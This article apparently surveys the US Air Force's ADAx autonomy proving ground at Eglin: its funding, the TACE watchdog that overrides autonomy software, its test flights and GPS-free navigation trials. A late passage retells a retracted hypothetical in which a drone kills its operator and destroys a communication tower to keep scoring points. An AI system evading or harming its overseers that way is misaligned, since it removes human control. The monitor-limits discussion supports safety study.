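# The ADAx Proving Ground: Testing Autonomy and AI at Eglin Air Force Base

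## What ADAx is, who runs it and who pays for it

The Autonomy, Data and AI Experimentation proving ground (ADAx) is a US Air Force arrangement for flight-testing autonomy software at Eglin Air Force Base in north-west Florida. Autonomy software chooses an aircraft's actions itself. The 96th Test Wing, the Eglin unit that tests aircraft, weapons and software, leads ADAx. AFWERX, the innovation arm of the Department of the Air Force, sponsors flights there through Autonomy Prime, a programme that tests companies' autonomy technology and tries to bring it into military use. ADAx was active by February 2023. Most public information about it comes from the Air Force's own press offices.

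A proving ground is a place where armed forces test equipment under controlled conditions, usually on land and in airspace they can close to everyone else. Eglin had such ranges long before ADAx. ADAx adds a team, some small test aircraft with safety software on board, and clearances to use the ranges that a visiting company would otherwise have to arrange itself.

### Why autonomy software is hard to test

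An autopilot carries out commands, such as holding a height, turning to a heading or flying to a point. Autonomy software decides what those commands should be. Given a stretch of coast to search, it plans the route, reacts to another aircraft and chooses when to turn back.

Conventional flight testing suits an autopilot better than it suits autonomy software. A test team lists the manoeuvres it plans to fly, safety reviewers assess the hazards of each, and the crew flies the list. Nobody can write the whole list beforehand for autonomy software, because the software picks its manoeuvres in the air, and a small difference in the wind or in a camera image may change its choice. Developers also want to fix a fault and fly again the same afternoon, but a careful reviewer would treat the changed program as something new to approve. Lt. Col. Bryan Ralston, who headed Autonomy Prime, gave this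 as a main reason for building the proving ground. He wanted a trusted "sandbox" in which developers would not have to seek a fresh test approval "every time we discover a bug in an algorithm" (Clouse, 2024, *AFWERX launches new Prime program*).

The solution is to set limits on the aircraft instead of scripting what it does. If the airspace holds no other traffic and a separate safety system (Eglin's is called TACE) can take control away from the autonomy software, reviewers can approve the limits once and worry less about each version of the software. This reasoning depends on how reliable the safety system is, and a new aircraft or payload would presumably still need its own review.

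These needs explain the choice of Duke Field, which Clouse places 10 miles north of Eglin. The airfield lies within restricted airspace, where the military can keep other aircraft out, and has "several safety mechanisms", which Clouse does not name. Companies there can correct their software in hours instead of weeks, according to Clouse. Getting to the first flight takes longer. The Air Force Test Center's *AI, autonomy proving ground hosts first 3rd-party developer*, from November 2023, puts the time from a contractor's test plan to its execution at "as little as" six weeks, but gives no comparable figure for an ordinary range.

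### From a request for information to a working range

AFWERX published its request for information on Autonomy Prime on 9 September 2022 and accepted responses until 31 October. Companies respond to such a request by describing what they have to offer, and nobody is committed to buying it. *AFWERX releases Autonomy Prime RFI* (Milligan, 2022) describes a plan already centred on the proving ground. AFWERX would set challenges around gaps in the technology, and companies would fly at the proving ground to compete for funding and later contracts. The plan covered physical sites and digital twins (computer models of the aircraft and ranges), and AFWERX hoped eventually to include ground vehicles and perhaps spacecraft.

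Eglin's own effort began on 28 February 2023, when specialists from across the base met under the ADAx name to plan new test programmes. Eglin Air Force Base's *Eglin steps up as proving ground for digital modernization effort* lists plans to drop autonomous drones from aircraft, improve communications, navigate by the Earth's magnetic field, and modify F-16s as flying test beds under a project called VENOM. Another project, Fast Open X-Platform, was intended to let crews install apps on an aircraft without touching the manufacturer's source code. Col. Tucker Hamilton, who commanded the 96th Operations Group and was also the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, wanted units to be able to try ideas without standard military processes slowing them down.

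Andrew Hunter, then the assistant secretary of the Air Force for acquisition, technology and logistics, formally approved Autonomy Prime in April 2023 after a final pitch from Ralston's team. In June Ralston told a conference that the programme had "soft launched" and would spend about six months building up the proving ground, with a goal of one or two tests a week. The first autonomous flight under ADAx took place on 20 July as part of APEX, its small-drone effort. The first outside developer came for a week of testing in October.

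AFWERX opened Autonomy Prime to industry on 30 January 2024 with a standing solicitation, the Innovative Capabilities Opening. Under it, AFWERX posts separate calls for "fly-offs", competitions in which companies' systems fly under the same conditions. AFWERX announced the first call, for ways to navigate small drones without GPS, in *Fly-Off #1 Opportunity Open for Submissions*.

ADAx had been flying drones for six months and had hosted a company by the time AFWERX opened the call to industry, so accounts that date ADAx itself to 2024 are wrong. The error is understandable because Eglin and AFWERX described its origins differently. Clouse, writing for the laboratory that AFWERX belongs to, presented the proving ground as the first of four lines of work that Autonomy Prime took up after Hunter's approval. But Eglin was using the ADAx name before Hunter had approved anything, and Clouse also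 dated the beginnings of Autonomy Prime to early 2023, months after the request for information had closed. Most likely, the wing and AFWERX were working on the same idea in parallel, and AFWERX used its programme to back an effort that Eglin had already named and started.

### Who does what

The division of labour has stayed fairly steady. The 96th Test Wing leads and hosts ADAx, with support from other Eglin units. People from the 413th Flight Test Squadron have run or monitored flights, and Maj. Riley Livermore was the lead for experimentation in 2023, according to King's *First autonomous flight advances AI proving ground forward*. AFWERX sponsors ADAx and looks for companies, which bring the software.

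The sources differ about a third partner. Eglin Air Force Base described ADAx in early 2023 as a joint venture of AFWERX and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), and the Test Center repeated that description in November. The CDAO is a Pentagon office that serves all the armed forces, as stated in Sandboxx's *Complete the mission or follow the rules?*, a 2023 article on a military news site. But a 2024 release on the Edwards Air Force Base website, about a company's demonstration of drone-control software near Eglin, describes ADAx as an effort of the "Air Force Chief Data and AI office", a different body with a very similar name.

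The 2023 version is more reliable on the founding because it comes from the base that runs ADAx, was written at the time and uses the Pentagon office's correct title. The 2024 wording could reflect a real change of sponsor, but it is a passing mention in a short item, and the writer may have confused two similar names. So the Pentagon's CDAO was a founding sponsor, and its role after 2023 is uncertain. AFWERX's role is clearer, since the Test Center still named it as the partner in navigation tests at Duke Field in August 2025.

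In April 2026 the Air Force Research Laboratory moved AFWERX into a new Technology Transition Office as part of a reorganisation. The office's job is to connect the laboratory and industry with the people who buy equipment. In *AFRL redesigns for strategic advantage* (2026), the laboratory promised that there would be no site closures or relocations.

The Air Force may also widen companies' access to its ranges. Brig. Gen. Mark Massaro, commander of the Air Force Test Center, said in October 2026 that the service was studying how the Army had opened five of its ranges to approved companies. *US Air Force, Army eye industry access on test ranges* (Seck, 2026) reports that Massaro had arranged smaller-scale access for specific tests when he commanded the 96th Test Wing, and that this yielded "a lot of lessons". The article doesn't name ADAx, so it is unclear how many of those lessons came from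 there. Massaro also acknowledged a security risk, because adversaries gather imagery of tests from above and the Air Force has to protect what it flies.

### The exclusion of weapons

In June 2023 AFWERX described the proving ground as a site for navigation and for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance technology. Breaking Defense's *AFWERX wants to build out autonomy ‘proving ground’ for testing new tech* (2023) paraphrases AFWERX as saying it would not be "focusing on systems that can employ weapons", which is weaker than a ban on them.

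The 2023 statement also fits AFWERX's part of the work better than it fits ADAx as a whole. Four months earlier, Eglin had put the VENOM F-16s on the ADAx agenda to evaluate "increasingly autonomous strike package capabilities". A strike package is a group of aircraft that attacks a target together. Autonomy Prime has also moved closer to weapons since then. AFWERX's *Autonomy Prime* page now lists a "Long-Range Kill Web" among the programme's interests, a military term for a network that links sensors to weapons. The 2023 statement is therefore a poor guide to what ADAx may be for in the long run, although none of this shows that anyone has tested an armed drone at Duke Field.

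### The money

Ralston told industry in June 2023 that the call for proposals would have to wait for an approved fiscal 2024 budget. Companies spend heavily on proposals, and Ralston did not want them to do so while the funding was uncertain. The call came out four months into fiscal 2024.

The $1.4 billion figure that most often appears near Autonomy Prime in official releases is AFWERX's entire annual budget, so it doesn't show what ADAx costs. That was the budget in early 2024, and the Air Force Research Laboratory was still giving the same number in 2026. AFWERX manages small-business research contracts for the whole Department of the Air Force, in every field of technology. It awarded $1.37 billion of contracts in fiscal 2025, according to Clouse (2026), in *AFWERX, SpaceWERX open new SBIR/STTR solicitations following reauthorization*. The Air Force and Space Force budget lines for small-business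 research came to about $1.35 billion that year. Nearly all of the $1.4 billion is therefore probably for small-business research, and Autonomy Prime is one of many programs that share it.

The defence research budget is divided into numbered lines called programme elements, and two of them are the most likely to include Autonomy Prime. The amounts below come from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), which lists every unclassified research line.

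| Programme element | Fiscal 2025, actual | Fiscal 2026, total | Fiscal 2027, request |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFWERX (0604009F) | $62.1m | $73.5m | $3.6m |
| Tech Transition Program (0604858F) | $246.3m | $455.8m | $166.1m |

Neither line has a separate entry for Autonomy Prime or ADAx, though the written justifications give slightly more detail. In the fiscal 2024 request, the Tech Transition line, then $210.8 million, included AFWERX Prime, the parent of Autonomy Prime. *Tech Transition Program*, a summary on HigherGov, a commercial site that tracks government spending, covers vertical flight and logistics under AFWERX Prime but gives no amount for autonomy. AFWERX Prime later appears under the AFWERX line. HigherGov's *AFWERX* summary for fiscal 2026 lists Autonomy Prime and an "Autonomy Proving Ground" among efforts that Congress paid for through "congressional adds", sums that legislators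 insert beyond what the service asked for. It also gives no amount for either.

The Air Force asked for only $18.5 million on the AFWERX line for fiscal 2026 and ended up with $73.5 million after Congress added money. Congress may do so again for 2027, so the $3.6 million request does not necessarily mean the programme is ending. The line's fall from $164.6 million in fiscal 2023 does not show how Autonomy Prime has fared either, because the same line has paid for Agility Prime, an electric-aircraft project. The Air Force planned to wind down that project in its 2026 request, according to Defense Daily's *AFWERX Agility Prime to Take Hit in FY 2026 Budget*.

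Individual contracts give some sense of scale. In 2023 AFWERX awarded the drone company Darkhive $5 million to integrate and test autonomy software on several types of drone. The drone maker RapidFlight won $10 million over 36 months for aircraft to test at the Autonomy Prime proving ground, according to AECCafe's *RapidFlight Secures $10 Million USAF AFWERX Autonomy Prime Contract*. The largest of these contracts is with Rise8, a software company whose Autonomy Prime contract rose from $100 million to $499 million in August 2025 (Smith, 2025). It is an indefinite-quantity contract, so $499 million is the most the government may order up to June 2030. The work is software development in Tampa, and nothing links the sum to flights at Eglin.

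Anthony Hix of the 413th Flight Test Squadron, who led the August 2025 navigation tests, gave the plainest statement of who pays for the flying. He said in the Air Force Test Center's *Autonomy Proving Ground advances with first alternative navigation flight* that small businesses could compete without having to "fund any of their own testing". The government therefore bears the cost, but how AFWERX, the 96th Test Wing and the CDAO split it is unknown. Cheaper testing was much of the reason for building ADAx, but without a budget figure an outsider cannot work out what a test flight there costs or whether it is cheaper than one on an ordinary range. Nor can an outsider tell whether the Air Force is expanding ADAx or letting it shrink.

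One recorded interruption to the funding began on 1 October 2025, when the law that authorises the small-business research programmes lapsed. AFWERX posted a notice on its Autonomy Prime page that new activity under the programmes had stopped but existing awards remained valid. The notice did not mention flights at Eglin, so the effect of the lapse on ADAx is unclear. Congress has since renewed the programmes through fiscal 2031, and AFWERX was taking proposals again by 29 April 2026.

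## The 2023 Osprey drone flights and the software that kept them in bounds

The first flights at ADAx tested a safety system rather than any company's software. On 20 July 2023, operators at Duke Field launched an Osprey MK III, a seven-foot, 50-pound drone, and switched control to its onboard autonomy software, which the team had programmed to leave the permitted airspace. King reports that each time the drone was about to cross the boundary, a program called the watchdog cut off the autonomy software and sent the drone to a safe point. The team flew five times over three days, for a total of 2.7 hours.

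These flights were the first tests under APEX, short for Autonomy Prime Environment for Experimentation. The Air Force Research Laboratory's Armament Directorate prepared the drone. Operators from the 416th Flight Test Squadron launched and recovered it, and the 413th Flight Test Squadron ran the tests. The 96th Operations Support Squadron helped make it possible to run APEX tests while crewed aircraft were using the airfield.

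Programming the software to misbehave was a sensible way to test the watchdog, because a program that worked properly might fly for weeks without going near the boundary. But the flights tested the watchdog on only one limit, which the team had set in advance and could measure. Maj. Riley Livermore wanted APEX to make drones "safe enough to be in close proximity to other aircraft", which depends on keeping a minimum distance from them, and King doesn't mention the team testing that. King also doesn't say how many times the drone approached the boundary or how close it came. Even if the watchdog worked every time in the five short flights, it could still have a fault that appears once in a hundred attempts.

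In the 2023 flights, the Osprey's autonomy software tried to fly out of bounds every time, and a separate program overrode it. The flights are therefore not evidence that the autonomy software had good judgement, and Sandboxx wrongly concluded that the drone's AI "made the right decision". The Osprey did not carry an outside developer's software until August 2025, according to the Air Force Test Center.

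### How TACE takes control

The watchdog is part of TACE (Testing of Autonomy in Complex Environments), a system from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) in Maryland. APL had been developing TACE for about ten years when it announced in 2023 that it was supplying the system to Autonomy Prime. Engineers call the general method runtime assurance, which means keeping a system safe while a controller they don't yet trust is running it. *RTAEval* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways of doing this. The safety logic can switch from the untrusted controller to a safe one, as the watchdog does, or it can filter the untrusted controller's commands.

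*Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2018), a conference paper by TACE's developers and Air Force engineers, gives the fullest public description of the software. Before a flight, the test director sets the limits and decides what the aircraft should do if it breaks each one. During the flight, TACE sits between the autonomy software and the autopilot. It checks the aircraft's telemetry, which includes data such as position, speed and orientation, against the limits. It also receives information from the ground about what else is in the area.

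If the aircraft breaks a limit, the watchdog takes control from the autonomy software and sends its own commands straight to the autopilot. The developers nicknamed this the "Al Haig button", after the US secretary of state who said he was in charge when President Reagan was shot in 1981. The aircraft then typically flies to a holding point and circles there. The test director can resume the test, repeat it under slightly different conditions or move on to another. The drone's ordinary radio link also stays in place so that a human can fly it directly.

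The Air Force tried TACE at Edwards Air Force Base in California before using it at Eglin. Engineers at Edwards ran the watchdog and the autonomy software on two separate Raspberry Pis, cheap computers the size of a bank card. On a shared computer, a crash in the autonomy software could stop the watchdog when the aircraft most needed it. Experimental software is likely to crash, so this separation is one of the more important parts of the design. The paper describing this setup predates the Osprey, whose own computers may be arranged differently.

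The Edwards team tested four kinds of violation:

- **Boundary:** the aircraft leaves an outer fence or enters a no-go zone inside it.
- **Proximity:** it comes too close to another real aircraft.
- **Lost link:** it loses contact with the ground.
- **Aircraft limits:** it exceeds what the airframe should do, for example by banking too steeply.

The watchdog is on board, so it can respond to a lost link without help from the ground. Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues stress this point in an earlier paper on TACE, *Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance* (2015). The proximity rule is presumably less effective without the link, because the watchdog would get no new reports of where other aircraft are. That is a good reason to treat a lost link as a violation in itself.

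Lowman and Van Besien (2017), in *Exploring Novel Approaches to the TACE Watchdog*, show how the watchdog could handle a boundary violation. About once a second, it compares the aircraft's coordinates with the edges of a box. If the aircraft is outside, the watchdog switches the autonomy software off and turns on a simple path planner, which steers the aircraft back towards the middle. Once the aircraft is inside again, the watchdog turns the planner off, lets the aircraft loiter briefly and switches the autonomy software back on. It also calculates the distance to the other aircraft and turns on an avoidance program if that distance falls below a threshold. This version was experimental, and the developers had not yet decided whether to adopt it.

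### Why the watchdog must act before the boundary

A fixed-wing drone can't stop in the air. It has to turn, and it keeps moving towards the boundary while it does so. The radius of a level turn is

r = v² / (g × tan φ)

where v is the aircraft's speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and φ is the angle of bank. The figures that follow are illustrative and are not Osprey data. At 25 m/s and 30 degrees of bank, the radius is about 110 m. An aircraft flying straight at the boundary needs that much room to turn until it is flying parallel to it. If the watchdog takes one second to react, the aircraft covers another 25 m first. It therefore has to begin its escape about 135 m short of the line.

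One second is a reasonable delay to assume for a watchdog that checks its limits once a second. The sum leaves out the time the aircraft needs to roll into the turn, errors in its measured position, and wind. A wind of 10 m/s blowing towards the boundary would add nearly 90 m, because the aircraft drifts throughout the turn.

A rule that triggers only when the aircraft crosses the true boundary, like the simple one in the 2017 slides, triggers too late. The test team has to set the software's boundary inside the real one or have the watchdog predict where the aircraft is heading. This may explain why descriptions of TACE differ. King says the watchdog acts just before a violation, while Johns Hopkins APL's *Runtime Safety Assurance for AFWERX Autonomy Prime* says TACE steps in once the aircraft has violated a limit. Both would be true if the Osprey crossed an inner boundary while still inside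 its permitted airspace. King doesn't give the margin the Eglin team used.

Developers can't use the space reserved for safe turns to test their software. In a test area one kilometre square, a 135 m margin along every side would leave just over half for the software under test. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) argues that the most valuable data on an autonomous system comes from near its operating limits. It recommends "guardrails", which modify the software's commands as it approaches a limit instead of ending its control. A guardrail might make the drone turn gently along the boundary and continue its search. That would save flying time, but the developer would then have to work out which parts of the flight resulted from the software's own commands.

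### Real aircraft and simulated targets

TACE can also make the autonomy software respond to simulated aircraft, vehicles and other objects. A program on the ground creates these objects and tracks their positions. The ground station discards any that the drone could not detect and sends the rest by radio. On board, a component that Scheidt and colleagues call the Stimulator models what the drone's sensors would pick up and passes the result to the autonomy software as if it were real sensor data.

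One test scenario at Edwards shows how this works alongside the watchdog. Two small Lynx drones, both carrying TACE, left the same holding point to search an area together. Their target was a simulated ground vehicle driving round an oval track. When one drone detected the vehicle, it sent the vehicle's position to the other, which flew over to help. The second drone then came too close to the first, breaking the rule on distance between real aircraft. The watchdogs ended the tracking task and sent the drones to different holding points so that they would not come together again.

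The autonomy software had not malfunctioned. Two cooperating drones are supposed to converge on a target, but doing so put them at risk of collision. Although the vehicle did not exist, the drones were real, so the watchdog had to apply its distance rule to real aircraft regardless of what else the software registered nearby.

Simulated objects make some tests much cheaper and safer. *Emerging Technologies CTF conducts first autonomous flight test* (Thuloweit, 2019) quotes Livermore, then a captain at Edwards, on how one real aircraft could fly in formation with a virtual wingman while TACE simulated the loss of GPS. But the drone's real sensors play no part in detecting a simulated object. If the software tracks a simulated lorry well, its planning probably works, but the drone's camera might still miss a real lorry under trees. King says TACE can provide simulated objects at Eglin, but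 describes the July 2023 flights only as tests of the watchdog.

### Earlier flights at Edwards

TACE had been flown for years before the Osprey flights. Its developers first flew it on small drones at the Army's Aberdeen test centre in Maryland, where they provoked boundary, proximity and bank-angle violations. Lutz and colleagues then reported ten test scenarios at Edwards, each harder than the last.

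Edwards's Emerging Technologies Combined Test Force flew TACE on a Lynx drone from 26 to 28 February 2019. The drone turned back towards its safe area as it approached a virtual border, and it tracked a simulated vehicle without human commands. Thuloweit calls this the unit's first autonomy flight test, although the paper by Lutz and colleagues had appeared the year before. Perhaps the developers had led the earlier tests and the unit was now running its own.

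On 25 July 2019 the same unit moved from a drone that had flown at 30 knots to a jet-powered one about 12 feet long that could reach about 250 knots. Casem writes in *TACE lays down foundation for future UAV test safety* that the plan was to let the aircraft fly itself out of its safe area and have TACE bring it back. The work was part of Skyborg, an Air Force Research Laboratory programme to develop autonomy for uncrewed aircraft.

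The higher speed matters because the turn radius grows with the square of the speed. Under the same illustrative assumptions, an aircraft at 30 knots needs a little under 60 m to avoid the boundary, and one at 250 knots needs about 3 km. A jet would probably bank more steeply, but even at 60 degrees it would need more than a kilometre. A watchdog that works on a slow drone therefore needs new margins, and probably new tests, before it can protect a faster aircraft.

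Eglin's 2023 test was very similar to the one at Edwards four years earlier and involved some of the same people. Livermore, who had led the autonomy work at Edwards, was leading experimentation at ADAx. Chris Eaton, formerly chief engineer of the Edwards unit, was managing TACE at Johns Hopkins. The Osprey flights are best seen as a check that a known safety system worked on a new drone at a new site. They were not a breakthrough in controlling AI, but the check was worth doing before any company's software flew there.

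### Hazards outside the limits

A watchdog checks only what someone has set it to check. If a drone ordered to search a stretch of coast searches only half of it, the watchdog does nothing as long as the drone stays inside the fence and clear of other aircraft. It also does nothing if the drone flies towards a crane that nobody marked on the map. Scheidt and colleagues designed TACE to accept new no-go zones during a flight, so the test team can add one once somebody notices the crane.

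The limits can also conflict. Lowman and Van Besien simulated one aircraft chasing another, which had rules against leaving the range and against getting too close. The two aircraft repeatedly crossed the range boundary until the pursued one more or less got away. Each rule was reasonable, but the watchdog could not satisfy both at once. It had to prioritize the more urgent danger, which kept changing.

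Mistakes in the watchdog's rules are another risk, since test teams may write different rules for each test. In early testing, the developers found a case that matched none of the states in the rules, so the watchdog issued no useful command and left the simulated aircraft adrift. Lowman and Van Besien proposed using a computer to prove certain properties of each set of rules before a flight, such as that at least one state always applies. This would have caught the fault and seems a good idea for any range that changes its rules often, but it is unclear whether Eglin does it. The fault also makes Scheidt and colleagues' promise of "guaranteed safe testing" look too strong.

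In May 2023, two months before the Osprey flew, Col. Tucker Hamilton, the public face of ADAx, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a drone simulation that had never taken place. In his story, the drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, and it killed its operator, who sometimes refused permission to strike. When training took away points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders, according to the account quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*. On 2 June the society added a notice saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the story was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023). Hamilton said the Air Force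 had "never run that experiment", but he still considered the outcome plausible. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that the simulation had happened and suggested that the remarks had been taken out of context. That explanation is not very convincing, because the society had quoted Hamilton as saying "We were training it in simulation". The story is not evidence of how a real drone behaves, but it illustrates the difficulty of forbidding dangerous acts one at a time, since TACE could keep a drone away from a communication tower only if someone had thought to draw a no-go zone around it.

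## Testing companies' software: landing, drone control and navigation without GPS

Three months after the Osprey's first flights, ADAx hosted its first outside developer, Near Earth Autonomy. The company was at Eglin from 23 to 27 October 2023 with its own software and computers and an eight-foot drone, the Griff 135. Over several short flights on the ranges north of the base, it showed the drone detecting objects and landing by itself. The Air Force Test Center mentions "several other features" without naming them.

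Landing is one of the harder tasks for a cargo drone because it may have to land where nobody has surveyed the ground. The *Near Earth Autonomy Success Report* from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, describes the company's system for avoiding unexpected obstacles and picking safe landing points on aircraft from small drones to full-size helicopters. The military wants such aircraft to replace supply convoys that an enemy can attack. The Griff 135 probably carried a version of the same system. The Test Center doesn't say how many landings the drone attempted or how often it failed to detect an object, so the week's tests show that these functions worked, but not how reliably.

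The company mainly wanted to test a setup with two computers, one running the complex autonomy functions and the other running the safety-critical software. Paul Bartlett, its head of systems engineering, called this a step towards a product ready for accreditation, or formal approval for use. An approving authority wants evidence that software behaves properly in all conditions. A developer can realistically provide that for a short program with a few fixed tasks, but hardly for one that interprets whatever the drone's sensors pick up. Because the two programs run on separate computers, the company can seek strict approval for the small safety program and keep changing the larger autonomy program.

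Like the separate watchdog computer at Edwards, this arrangement guards against a crash in the autonomy software. It offers less protection against a command that is wrong but looks normal. If the autonomy computer classifies a pond as a field, the safety computer can prevent the landing only if it can check the ground independently.

The Test Center's claim that ADAx could fly a contractor's test plan in as little as six weeks dates from this visit. Six weeks is a best case, and the contractor may not have been Near Earth Autonomy. The nearest comparison is from the Army. Its secretary, Dan Driscoll, said in August 2026 that a company could wait 12 to 18 months to test its equipment (Toropin, 2026, *Army opens test ranges to small companies*). Six weeks is roughly a tenth of that, but Driscoll was arguing for reform and had reason to pick bad cases, and the ADAx figure covers only the time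 after a company has a test plan.

In March 2026 Near Earth Autonomy won a Navy contract for technology to help small drones resupply the Marine Corps where GPS and communications are unreliable, according to AIN's *Near Earth Autonomy Wins U.S. Navy Contract for Maritime Drone Operations* (2026). No public source connects the contract to the week at Eglin.

### Sky Pad's common display

The next public event was on 1 May 2024, when Sky Pad, a software company with an AFWERX award, showed Eglin personnel a common display for controlling different types of drone. The demonstration was near Fort Walton Beach, beside the base. Drone makers often supply their own control screens, so an operator who changes drones may have to learn a new one. According to Edwards Air Force Base, Sky Pad's display runs on off-the-shelf equipment and lets several people watch the same drone's progress over the internet.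 The company was promoting it for monitoring base gates, search and rescue, and emergency response.

This looks more like a product demonstration than a test, because there is no published measure of whether operators learned faster or made fewer mistakes. It did fit Autonomy Prime's interests at the time, when AFWERX listed a "Multi-Vehicle Control Interface" as one of the programme's four lines of work. The heading has since disappeared from its page.

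### Why GPS fails

The largest outside effort at ADAx is the fly-off for alternative navigation, meaning ways for an aircraft to find its position without GPS. A GPS receiver picks up radio signals from satellites more than 10,000 miles away. Each signal carries the time the satellite sent it, and the receiver multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get the distance to the satellite. The receiver needs at least four satellites because it must solve for four unknowns: three coordinates and the error in its own clock.

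GPS signals are very faint when they reach a receiver, so a modest transmitter nearby can drown them out, which is called jamming. Spoofing means sending counterfeit signals that cause the receiver to calculate a false position. It can be more dangerous than jamming because a jammed receiver usually shows that it has lost its fix, while a spoofed one may keep giving a position that is miles off.

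Russian forces jam satellite navigation in Ukraine and around the Baltic, and jamming has made ships wait for daylight to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How This Tiny Drone Could Help Aircrews Navigate Without GPS*. The United States is launching satellites with signals that are harder to jam, but the military also wants navigation methods that don't need satellites.

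### The techniques AFWERX asked for

AFWERX named five techniques in its call for small-drone navigation and allowed others. Companies could combine them, which is the sensible choice because each has weaknesses.

Inertial navigation uses sensors that measure the aircraft's acceleration and rotation. Starting from a known point, a computer adds up these measurements to work out how far the aircraft has gone and in which direction. Nobody can jam it, since it needs no outside signal, but its errors accumulate. A constant error b in measured acceleration produces a position error of about

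e = ½ × b × t²

after time t. Suppose a cheap sensor is wrong by a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, or 0.0098 m/s². (The figures here and below are illustrative and do not come from the fly-off.) The position is about 18 m out after one minute and nearly 1.8 km out after ten. Better sensors drift more slowly, but they tend to be heavier and more expensive. A small drone therefore needs something to correct the drift.

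Software can find an aircraft's position without GPS by matching a camera's view of the ground to stored satellite images. The method has trouble in darkness or cloud, over open water, and wherever snow, floods or shelling have changed the ground since the images were taken. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Rapid Integration, Enhanced Accuracy* describes an Air Force test in which a vision system from AEVEX Aerospace, combined with inertial sensors, kept an accurate position in simulated GPS-denied conditions.

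The call's phrase "timing propagation via signals" appears to cover what engineers call signals of opportunity. The drone receives signals from mobile-phone masts, radio stations or television transmitters and works out its position from their arrival times. These signals are much stronger than those from GPS satellites, but the transmitters were not built for navigation and their clocks may not be synchronized. Even a timing error of a millionth of a second matters, because radio waves travel 300 m in that time. The method also needs transmitters at known locations, but there are few at sea, and an enemy can switch off those on its own territory.

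Magnetic navigation relies on rocks in the Earth's crust, which make the magnetic field slightly stronger in some places than in others. The aircraft measures these variations along its route, even in darkness or cloud, and matches them to a map. The main difficulty is that the aircraft's lights, transmitters and computers produce their own magnetic fields, so developers use AI to separate the crust's signal from that noise. The Air Force tested a magnetic system the size of a small fridge on a C-17 transport in 2023, and a C-17 crew used a magnetic system as its primary means of navigation the next year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A fridge-sized system would not fit in a seven-foot drone, and a drone that small can't keep its sensor far from the engine and electronics.

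Aircraft can navigate by the Sun and stars, as sailors long have. The aircraft measures the angle of the Sun or a star above the horizontal, then calculates its position using an accurate clock and an almanac. The method fails under cloud, and stars are hard to detect by day. The aircraft also needs to know precisely which way is down. An error of one degree in the vertical puts the position out by 60 nautical miles (111 km), and a tenth of a degree puts it out by about 11 km. A small drone in the wind would struggle to measure the vertical more accurately than that, and the Sun is probably more useful to it as a compass.

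### From 50 proposals to one reported set of flights

The call was open from 31 January to 1 August 2024. Companies sent a pitch of no more than ten slides, and AFWERX would ask the promising ones for a full proposal. AFWERX (2024) planned to judge the systems on accuracy, what they require of the aircraft, cost and ease of integration. The winners would get prototype agreements and fly their systems on a test aircraft. These agreements fall outside the usual procurement rules and can lead to production contracts.

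The call drew more than 50 proposals. AFWERX said after the deadline that its team was working to "award contracts, and start flying!", but no list of winners is public. The $10 million award that the drone maker RapidFlight received while the call was open was not a result of it. According to RapidFlight (2024), that award was for a customisable fixed-wing aircraft called the SPX, not for navigation.

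The first reported flights took place in mid-August 2025, a year after the call closed. An operator at Duke Field used a hand controller for takeoff. The Osprey's autonomy software then took over, relying on a company's navigation software for location and guidance, while flight controllers watched through several cameras. The Air Force Test Center says this work "aligns with" the fly-offs, which leaves some doubt about whether the flights were a competitive round or a rehearsal for one. The Test Center doesn't name the company or say which navigation technique its software used.

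Near Earth Autonomy brought its own drone in 2023, so a good landing could have been due to the software, the sensors or the aircraft. These flights, in 2025, were the first to use a company's software on the Osprey, which the Air Force can lend to one developer after another. That makes it possible to compare developers' software fairly, and a small company doesn't have to supply an aircraft.

The year's wait also gives context for the six-week claim. More than 18 months passed between the opening of the call and the August flights. Range clearances may have been quick, but choosing companies, agreeing contracts and fitting the software to the Osprey probably took longer.

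### How a black-box test compares systems

Lt. Col. Jonathan Gilbert, who heads the AFWERX division that includes Autonomy Prime, called the fly-off a "black-box test environment". In a black-box test, the testers look only at a system's output, not at how it works inside. Here the output is a stream of estimated positions, and the testers can measure the error in each one as its distance from the drone's true position. They would normally get the true position from a trusted GPS receiver whose data they withhold from the software under test.

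Magnetic and camera navigation systems work very differently, but both produce positions, so the testers can score them on the same scale. Companies also don't have to reveal their code. But the testers can't tell from the score alone why a system failed.

The choice of error measure can also change which system ranks higher. Suppose system A is always 20 m out, while system B is 5 m out for 95% of the flight and 200 m out for the rest. B has the lower average error, at about 15 m. But engineers often use the root mean square, which penalises large errors more heavily because it squares the errors before averaging them. On that measure, A scores 20 m and B scores 45 m. B might be better for mapping a field but worse for flying near a mast.

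A fair comparison of navigation systems also requires the same flying conditions. The Test Center describes "cloudless bright blue skies" during the August flights, which are ideal for a camera or a Sun sensor but make no difference to a magnetic system. Short flights make inertial navigation look more accurate than it would on longer ones, because drift has little time to build up. A fair comparison would repeat the same routes at night, in cloud and over water, and there is no public sign yet that ADAx has done so.

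Navigation tests also create a safety problem that the 2023 flights did not have. If the software's position estimate is off by 200 m, the drone can cross a boundary while its own data show it inside. The watchdog therefore needs a separate, reliable source of position, presumably GPS.

No accuracy figures from the fly-off are public, nor is there any public record of later flights. Companies receive official Air Force test reports, so measurements probably exist. Until they are published, outsiders can't tell whether any of the systems would get a drone home without GPS.

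### How many tests ADAx has run

In June 2023, Ralston's goal for Autonomy Prime was one or two tests a week. At that rate, the 108 weeks between the Osprey's first flight and the flight on 15 August 2025 would have included 108 to 216 tests. Public accounts describe four events in that period: the first Osprey flights, Near Earth Autonomy's week, Sky Pad's demonstration and the navigation flights.

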